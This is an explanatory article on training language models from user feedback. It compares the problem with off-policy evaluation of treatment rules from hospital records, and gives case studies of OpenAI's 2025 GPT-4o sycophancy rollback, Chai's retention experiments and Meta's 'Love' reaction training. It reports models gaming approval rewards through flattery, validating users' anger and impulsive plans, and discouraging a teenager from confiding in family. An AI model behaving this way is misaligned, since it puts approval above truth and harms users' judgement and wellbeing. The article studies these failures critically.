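# How AI systems can learn from live user feedback without losing their alignment

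## Learning from users and learning from patients: the shared problem

Some AI systems keep learning from their users after release. Their developers record thumbs-up clicks, accepted suggestions, return visits and follow-up messages, turn these into a score, and train the next version of the system to score higher. Real users bring tasks that no test set contains, so this can improve a model in ways that laboratory training cannot. But the training then depends on people who may reward flattery, overlook errors or click for reasons of their own. Medicine has an older, related problem. Hospitals have records of what doctors did and how patients fared, and researchers want to use them to find a better treatment rule without trying bad rules on sick people.

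### How a language model learns from rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The model is therefore a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. The situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the reply. A doctor's prescribing habits are a policy in the same sense.

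OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make higher-rated replies more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, user approval and other qualities, and how much each one counts shapes the model's behaviour.

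Usually no person rates each reply. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines a common approach in which developers collect human judgements, train a second model to predict them, and use the predictions of this "preference model" as the reward. These predictions are a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants.

The adjustment itself often follows a formula called the policy gradient. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it for a code-completion model made by their company, Cursor. In its simplest form it reads

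$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

where *s* is the situation, *a* the action, *R* the reward, π the policy and *J* the average reward. In words: let the policy act, observe the reward, and shift the weights so that the action becomes more probable in proportion to the reward it earned. The formula works only on *on-policy data*, which the same version of the model produced. After a single update, the existing records come from a slightly different policy. A developer can then deploy the new version and collect fresh data, which is Cursor's answer, or correct the old data mathematically, which is what clinical researchers usually have to do.

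### What users supply

Explicit ratings are the simplest signal. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the users who give ratings are not a random sample, and Sharma and colleagues warn that rated conversations may over-represent problematic ones.

User behaviour is a more plentiful source of feedback. A proxy reward that comes from behaviour, such as reactions, accepted suggestions or return visits, is an *engagement signal*. Cursor's engineers look at whether a programmer accepts a suggestion, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) also measures whether an edit by the company's coding agent persists in the user's code. These signals vary a good deal in quality. Code that a programmer keeps probably does what they needed, but a return visit could equally reflect usefulness or dependence.

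Systems can also learn from what the user says next. Asking for feedback can be disruptive, so Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for it in existing chat logs. Training on the content of users' follow-ups helped on short questions but not on longer and more complex ones. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as feedback. The system in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses one model call to decide whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result and, if it is, a second call to score it. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort do not count as clear verdicts.

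Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a score. In one of their examples a user asks for a bare yes or no, the model answers with a full sentence, and the user complains. The software gives the same model the original question with the complaint attached, and recomputes the probability of each token in the original reply. The learning signal is

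$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where *x* is the conversation, *o* the user's follow-up, *y*ᵢ the token in question and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ the tokens before it. Tokens that look worse in hindsight get a negative value, and training makes them rarer. After training on 14,000 real conversations, an open model with eight billion parameters rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of reply quality, and gained on the other tests too. A smaller model from the same family gained more on that benchmark but slipped from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard technical prompts.

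These results are better than Liu and colleagues' and suggest that follow-ups hold usable information, but they don't settle whether training on it leads to better behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the hidden preferences of whoever is talking to the model, so it would teach the model to flatter a user who wants flattery.

### Three speeds of learning

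The slowest way to use these signals is occasional retraining on logs. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in roughly its first year. Each update combined separately tested changes. Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours for a new *checkpoint* of its completion model and the data for the next step, and about five hours for each cycle of its coding agent. A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights, which engineers can test, deploy or restore.

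An AI system can use memory to change its behaviour without training. It stores notes, rules or past conversations and adds the relevant ones to the model's input, leaving the weights fixed. *LiSA* (2026) applies this to a guardrail, a filter that allows or refuses requests. Users report wrong decisions, and the system periodically uses these reports to update a memory of policies without changing the base filter. *CLaaS* (2026) argues that the weights should be updated instead because the context a model can draw on is transient and limited. Keeping the weights fixed also does not make a system safe. OpenAI found that in some cases user memory worsened *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

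*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistical problems, uses "online" for learning during a deployment, where the algorithm updates its policy from incoming data while it continues to act. Offline learning uses stored data, typically between deployments. In the strictest version of online learning, the weights change after every interaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this, although they trained on logs for the benchmark results above.

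None of the three speeds meets the strict standard for online learning. Retraining on logs is offline, and memory can change the next reply but doesn't train the model. Cursor's loop comes closest, and its engineers call it online, but the data arrives in large batches and each checkpoint stays fixed until another replaces it. This has a practical benefit, since engineers can test a fixed checkpoint before releasing it to users.

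### How alignment erodes while the reward rises

For a system that learns from its users, *alignment* can simply mean keeping to stated behavioural standards. OpenAI's standards are in its public Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company starts from the principles in that document and uses signals such as thumbs ratings to teach its models how to apply them. Under this definition, a developer can check alignment separately from the reward, and one can rise while the other falls.

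Suppose a developer rewards a model with a weighted average of two scores, one for adherence to the standard and one for expected user approval. In this invented example, a candid reply earns 0.8 for adherence and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering reply earns 0.5 and 0.8. With 20% of the weight on approval, the candid reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.56. With 70%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.71 to 0.66. Whenever approval has more than 60% of the weight, training makes the flattering reply more common. At 70%, the combined reward climbs towards 0.71 while adherence falls towards 0.5, so an engineer who watches only the reward will see steady progress. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve, or that damage, the goal it stands for. OpenAI gave an explanation of this general kind for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

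The example assumes that users approve of replies that work against them, and good evidence shows that they sometimes do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, who received AI advice on an interpersonal conflict that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. Compared with participants who received disapproving replies, those who received endorsing ones rated them 9 to 15% higher in quality, were 13% more likely to say they would return, and were 10 to 28% less willing to repair the conflict. The smallest drop in willingness, 10%, came from live chats about participants' own past conflicts, probably the most realistic setting. The experiments had no neutral condition and relied mainly on stated intentions.

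Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from ordinary use of Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, approval was also above the baseline where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below it where they had acted on the assistant's words in ways they often regretted. Ratings seem to reflect the harm that users notice. The data is observational, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

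Putting a preference model between the raw clicks and the training may help somewhat. Sharma and colleagues used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 replies, and the rate of disempowering replies did not change substantially. The model did not favor such replies, as users appeared to, but it didn't select against them either.

### Judging a new treatment policy from old records

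Doctors treat patients according to some policy, mostly unwritten, and the records show each patient's condition, treatment and outcome. Someone then proposes a different policy, perhaps one that an algorithm learned from those records. The doctors' policy is the *baseline policy*, the trusted version already in use, against which to judge an update. For instance, *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* compares a learned policy with physicians' actual practice, random choice, and a rule that always picks the most common setting.

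Averaging the recorded outcomes will not show how the new policy would do. As *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* points out, those outcomes reflect the performance of the clinicians' policy. *Off-policy evaluation* is the estimation of a new policy's performance from data that an older one produced, and much of it rests on one identity. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, state it for harms, but it holds for any outcome *Y*:

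$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}\left[Y\right] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)}\,Y\right]$$

Here *x* is the patient's condition and *a* is the treatment. The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The average on the right already weights each action by its old probability, which cancels the denominator, so each action ends up weighted by its new probability.

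Suppose doctors treat 100 similar patients, giving treatment A with probability 0.8 and treatment B with probability 0.2. Of the 80 patients who receive A, 48 recover, and of the 20 who receive B, 14 recover, for a total of 62 recoveries. A proposed policy would choose A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. To estimate its results, we weight each recovery by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for A and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for B. The 48 recoveries on A then count as 18 and the 14 on B count as 49. This gives an estimate of 67 recoveries per 100 patients, five more than under the current policy, without treating anyone under the new one.

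The estimate is fragile, though, because every recovery on B counts three and a half times. If 12 patients had recovered on B instead of 14, the estimate would have been 60, no better than the actual number of recoveries under the baseline. The problem grows with the number of decisions, because the ratios multiply. A language model makes a decision at every token, so if a new version makes each token in a 200-token reply just 5% more likely, the likelihood ratio for the whole reply is about 17,000.

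The identity also requires that the old policy sometimes chose each action the new one would take, and that the world responds to each action as it did before. There must also be no *confounding*, an unrecorded factor that affects both the action and the outcome. If doctors gave B to patients who looked stronger in ways that nobody wrote down, the 70% recovery rate is partly due to the patients' strength, and no reweighting will remove that effect.

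Finally, the old policy's probabilities have to be known, and doctors do not record theirs. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* describes another problem in sepsis care. A policy of never treating critical patients could get a misleadingly high score. Doctors so rarely withhold treatment from these patients that the records of those who died receive weights near zero, and their deaths barely affect the estimate. A favourable estimate can therefore justify a trial but can't replace one. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* estimates that a learned policy would significantly improve outcomes, but notes that the result requires prospective validation.

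AI developers can meet the same obstacle. Kleine Buening and colleagues worked with logged replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They could not obtain the token probabilities for those replies, so they used a biased approximation. A company that trains on its own model's replies has an advantage over any hospital because it can log the exact probability of everything the model wrote.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

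Both fields also have to decide what to measure. The outcome that matters often arrives late, so researchers use a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement that stands in for it. Blood pressure, for example, can be a surrogate for strokes. Gazi and colleagues describe the same practice in reinforcement learning. When the goal is, say, cardiovascular health after six months, designers build a reward from earlier outcomes that are causally linked to it. A thumbs-up is a surrogate endpoint for lasting benefit, but usually nobody has established that the two are linked.

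| Clinic | Chatbot | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | User | The user produces the feedback; survival needs no rating |
| Treatment | Reply | A reply can change the user's opinion of that reply |
| Doctors' usual practice | Model now in use | The developer can know the model's action probabilities |
| Health outcome | Lasting benefit | Hospitals record deaths; a chat log rarely shows lasting benefit |
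| Surrogate endpoint | Thumbs-up | A blood test does not respond to persuasion |

The most serious mismatch is that a chatbot can influence its own feedback. A drug may improve a blood test without helping the patient, but it does not do so by changing the judgment of the people who run the test. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic replies made the participants who rated them surer that they were right and more trusting of the model, which they often described as objective or fair. Off-policy evaluation does not protect against this. If the outcome *Y* is a thumbs-up, it could estimate quite accurately that a more flattering model would collect more of them, and so favor that model. The difference from medicine is one of degree, since patients also report their own pain and mood, and a health app can lose the people it annoys. But a clinical researcher can often use an outcome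 that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the treatment, while a chatbot developer often has no such outcome in the data.

Three questions therefore apply to any such system, clinical or conversational. The first is what limited *policy drift*, the change in behaviour relative to the baseline policy. It might be a cap on KL divergence (the average, under the new policy, of the log likelihood ratio between the new and baseline policies), a reviewer who could stop a release, or nothing. The second is what the training rewarded, and whether the system could earn that reward without benefiting the person who supplied it. The third is what the method guaranteed. A safety test, a statistical check on data not used in training, can show that an update stays within a stated rate of harm, but only for the harm that somebody chose to measure and only while the test's assumptions hold.

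## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had seen that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. On Monday it started to withdraw the update. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds detail from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, and differs from OpenAI's accounts in places.

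### How the update passed its tests

According to OpenAI, the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many slightly different versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. Inside the company, engineers called the version that did best HH.

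OpenAI's checks before a release included offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts and cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked with the model at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, measuring their thumbs ratings, their preferences between replies shown side by side, and their usage. It had no deployment check for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

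The offline results looked good. Four employees told the Times that users in the A/B test preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back daily. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure of success for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

The A/B test had a basic weakness because it counted thumbs-ups, which training had already pushed the model to earn. Such a test can show that training failed to please users, but not that pleasing them was the wrong aim. Return visits are a separate measurement, but people may also come back for flattery. Adding more users to the test would have made the result more precise without correcting this problem.

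OpenAI says that some of the human testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off", some worried more about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The Times reported what appears to be a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became a formal finding, but they give different impressions of how much the company knew.

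OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison agreed, and thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' "vibe checks". A tester's feeling that something is off is weak evidence, and a company that stopped every release a tester disliked would lose many good ones. But these testers had doubts about behaviour that none of the measurements covered, so the good scores were no reason to dismiss them.

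### How an extra reward can reverse a preference

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favors more agreeable replies, and so probably amplified the shift. The company gave no weights. In the earlier invented example, a flattering reply outscored a candid one once approval had enough weight. The same can happen when nobody lowers the weight of the primary signal and engineers simply add a new reward to it:

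$$R = R_{\text{primary}} + w\,R_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. With *w* = 1, the flattering reply has the higher total, 1.4 to 1.3, although the candid one scores higher on the primary signal.

Testing each change separately can miss this. If *w* is 0.5, the candid reply still wins, 1.05 to 1.00. Another team might add a reward for replies that fit what the system remembers about the user, which after weighting gives 0.25 to the candid reply and 0.35 to the flattering one. With this change alone, the candid reply wins, 1.05 to 0.95. Both changes therefore pass when tested separately, but when they are combined the flattering reply wins, 1.35 to 1.30.

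Other accounts of the cause are simpler. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examining HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. If a single weight caused the problem, OpenAI could fix it by lowering that weight, but if the combination of changes caused it, engineers would have to test the complete model for sycophancy every time, whatever the separate tests had found.

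### The rollback and its baseline

OpenAI first addressed the problem late on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This took effect quickly because it required no training. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in production. It notes that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's replies less than further training does.

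OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, released in late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. They cite a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. Both descriptions can be true, since GG could be more balanced than HH and still flatter people. If OpenAI had gone back further, it would have lost the improvements in mathematics, science and coding that came with GG.

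A rollback restores the previous version of a model, which may have problems of its own. Suppose a company accepts any update that is at most 10% more sycophantic than the version before it. After five updates, the model could be 61% more sycophantic than the original even though every update passed. If the fifth update then causes a scandal and the company rolls it back, the model could still be 46% more sycophantic than the original. To catch this drift, a developer needs to compare each update with a fixed reference, such as an old checkpoint or a standard from outside the company.

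Human judgement can provide such a standard. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed the writer's conduct 51% of the time on average. In an example quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site, somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". Forum readers have their own biases, but the results held up against judgements from paid online workers.

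The state of the baseline matters because people kept using it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT acted as an echo chamber for some users throughout the spring and summer of 2025. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. They gathered these cases as journalists, without a comparison group, so we can't tell from the count how often the chatbot caused a crisis or made one worse.

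By November 2025 OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April, filed one of them in August. The Times reports that Raine had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March and that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. Those conversations began before OpenAI released HH, so HH can't have caused them to start. After the lawsuit the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

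### What flattering answers do to people

The preference for HH in the A/B test fits the three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which participants preferred the replies that left them less willing to repair a conflict. In two of the experiments, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or sided with the forum's readers, then wrote a message to the other person and rated how right they felt. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn live chat. The researchers set the flattering chatbot to endorse users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

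Participants who received endorsing replies rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right in the two imagined settings, and 25% more in the live chat. They also trusted the model's competence and integrity 6 to 9% more. Participants' messages are perhaps the most telling evidence, because they are closer to behaviour than ratings are. In an exploratory analysis, about 75% of people who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

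One experiment compared warm, human-sounding replies with neutral, machine-like ones and found no difference in how far the flattery shifted people's judgement. In another, participants were told that either a person or an AI had written the reply. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice lower, but the advice influenced them just as much. Making a sycophantic model sound cooler, or labelling its advice as machine-made, is therefore unlikely to remove the harm.

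These effects help explain how a thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal can go wrong even when most clicks are sensible. In the live chat, endorsement raised quality ratings by only 9%. But even a small difference can affect reinforcement learning if it is consistent, because training reinforces it over a very large number of replies.

The experiments were limited to participants in the United States, and a single session can't measure the effects of months of flattery. A neutral comparison is also hard to find, since people often read replies that were meant to be neutral as endorsement. Evidence on longer use is weaker. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more,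 so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, but it does mean that heavy use is a poor sign of benefit.

### Memory can add to the problem

A model can also become more sycophantic without retraining, because of what the system has stored about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, and the students made an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile that software had generated from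 that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

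For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the full record it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile may matter more than the information in it. Some of the increase is unrelated to the user. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated synthetic conversations, sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

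The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini on politics. When a model could infer a student's political views from the history, its explanations of policy moved closer to those views by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Otherwise, the explanations did not move significantly.

The sample was small and the researchers built the memory profiles themselves, so the results can't be used to determine how much ChatGPT's own memory contributed to HH. The study does reveal a gap in testing. An offline evaluation that starts every conversation without memory could have measured a 30% sycophancy rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the rate for a user with a memory profile was more than twice that. Restoring an older checkpoint also doesn't by itself delete the stored profiles, so part of the problem can remain after a rollback.

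### What OpenAI promised and what it has published since

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, train models away from sycophancy, let more users test new versions before release, and offer a choice of default personalities. In its second statement, it said it would also add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against the model was qualitative. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

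The clearest follow-up was GPT-5, released in August 2025, which OpenAI trained with a reward based on how sycophantic replies were. On an offline test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paid users.

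This is a substantial improvement, and the live measurement addresses the gap in testing that allowed HH to be released. But a sycophancy score is a proxy reward, and if the same grader both trains and tests a model, the model may learn to score well with that grader. And the improvement is measured against GPT-4o, which, according to the Times, had already drifted, so a large relative fall could still leave a lot of sycophancy. OpenAI also continued to train on user behaviour in another part of the system. GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers each question, is continuously trained on signals that include users' preferences and when they switch models.

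After GPT-5, OpenAI's published tests focused more on users in distress. In October 2025 it reported that its work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour. It also added evaluations for delusions and mania, and for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, to its standard safety review before releases.

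The next release tested OpenAI's promise to block launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both new models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the offline test of emotional reliance. On live traffic, Instant also appeared to do worse, though with low statistical confidence, while Thinking improved. The addendum gives no separate sycophancy score. OpenAI released both models and said it was investigating further. That may have been reasonable, since Instant still did better than the August version. But it shows that even when a test can block a launch, the company still decides how much deterioration to accept.

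A/B tests are weak at finding rare harms because the tests are small and bad replies are very uncommon, so the estimates have wide error bars. OpenAI researchers later measured emotional reliance in consecutive models at 12.6 and 32.1 per 100,000 replies. At those rates, an A/B test with 20,000 replies from each model would find about 2.5 cases from the first and 6.4 from the second, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. HH was a different case, because its flattery was common enough for users to complain right away. The sample was large enough to detect it, but the test used the wrong measure.

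Those two rates come from a method that OpenAI developed to forecast such problems before releasing a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the candidate model write a new one. They used another model to count undesired replies. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 kinds of behaviour and compared the forecasts with what happened after release, and the typical error was modest. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases, but warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

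One of the inaccurate forecasts was for emotional reliance. Williams and colleagues predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, slightly fewer than the 12.6 they had measured for GPT-5.2, but the actual figure was 32.1. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce. Their 20 categories include one for reinforcing delusional beliefs but no category named sycophancy, so the everyday flattery that Cheng and colleagues studied could increase without appearing in these figures.

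OpenAI has also found a safer use for user reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can search users' responses for signs that a model has misbehaved in a way nobody anticipated. A complaint prompts an investigation instead of feeding directly into a reward. The method still depends on users noticing the problem, and people who enjoy flattery have little reason to complain about it.

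OpenAI's 2026 system cards continue the shift in focus towards emotional reliance. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the model holds long conversations with a simulated user that adapts to its replies. The model did somewhat worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant, and live tests showed no increase in bad replies. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports better results on emotional reliance among users under 18, but none of the seven points in its opening safety overview mentions sycophancy. OpenAI now tests much more than it did in April 2025, but since GPT-5 its progress on dependence and delusion has been easier to follow than its progress on ordinary flattery.

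OpenAI's public position on engagement is mixed. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. But it also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was useful.

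That inference is doubtful. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, endorsing replies made people more likely to say they would return, and the Times sources say that HH made users more likely to actually return each day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. According to four employees, his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

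## Meta's training on "love" reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to mark it with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method they call RLUF to train a language model to earn more of these "Love" reactions. They tried three weights for the reactions and published how each affected the model's helpfulness and safety scores, whereas OpenAI never published the weight it gave to thumbs-up clicks in the April 2025 update.

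### Chai's retention experiments

Other companies had already tuned chatbots for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The stated aim was to keep users coming back. The researchers took their labels from whether users kept chatting after a reply, whether they asked for a different one, and how many stars they gave when the app asked for a rating.

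The researchers trained a small reward model on millions of labelled replies to predict engagement. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the software showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's weights stayed fixed, so switching off the reward model would have undone the change. Over 30 days, the researchers compared chatbots using three versions of the reward model with a chatbot that had none.

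| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that increased conversation length the most increased retention the least, so two engagement measures from the same app can lead to different choices of model. Star ratings were less useful. About 84% were the maximum of four stars, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

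Irvine and colleagues did not test whether the selected replies were honest or safe, or whether the people who stayed were better off.

### From hearts to a reward model

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. They compared how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down predicted whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for how much they used the chatbot on that day. Hearts were the strongest positive predictor. But people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often, so training a model to earn more hearts wouldn't necessarily make users return more often. The researchers published no retention figures for the models they later trained.

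Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart. The researchers built a training set of one million replies and raised the share with hearts to 10%, so that the reward model had enough positive examples to learn from. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label *y* that was 1 for a heart and 0 otherwise. A Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters learned to estimate the probability of a heart, *p*, by minimising

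$$L = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. The researchers call this reward model P[Love]. Its zeros are ambiguous, because a user who found a reply excellent but did not press the heart counts the same as a user whom the reply misled.

On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scored a random reply with a heart higher than a random reply without one 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score replies from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in live tests. The researchers concluded that the company could use P[Love] to screen new models, alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

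P[Love] gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to correct this. P[Love] was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the researchers considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

### What each weighting did

The researchers started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used three rewards. The helpfulness reward predicted which replies expert annotators would prefer, the safety reward penalised harmful replies, and the third was P[Love]. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the best-scoring one, while a KL penalty discouraged large departures from the starting model. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. The weight for P[Love] was 0 in the baseline model, 0.1 in the "moderate"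 model and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Each model then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live heart rate against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
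| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 19% to 37%, and the interval for the moderate model's rise is 1% to 19%. These intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person may write many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The moderate model's gain is therefore not very certain.

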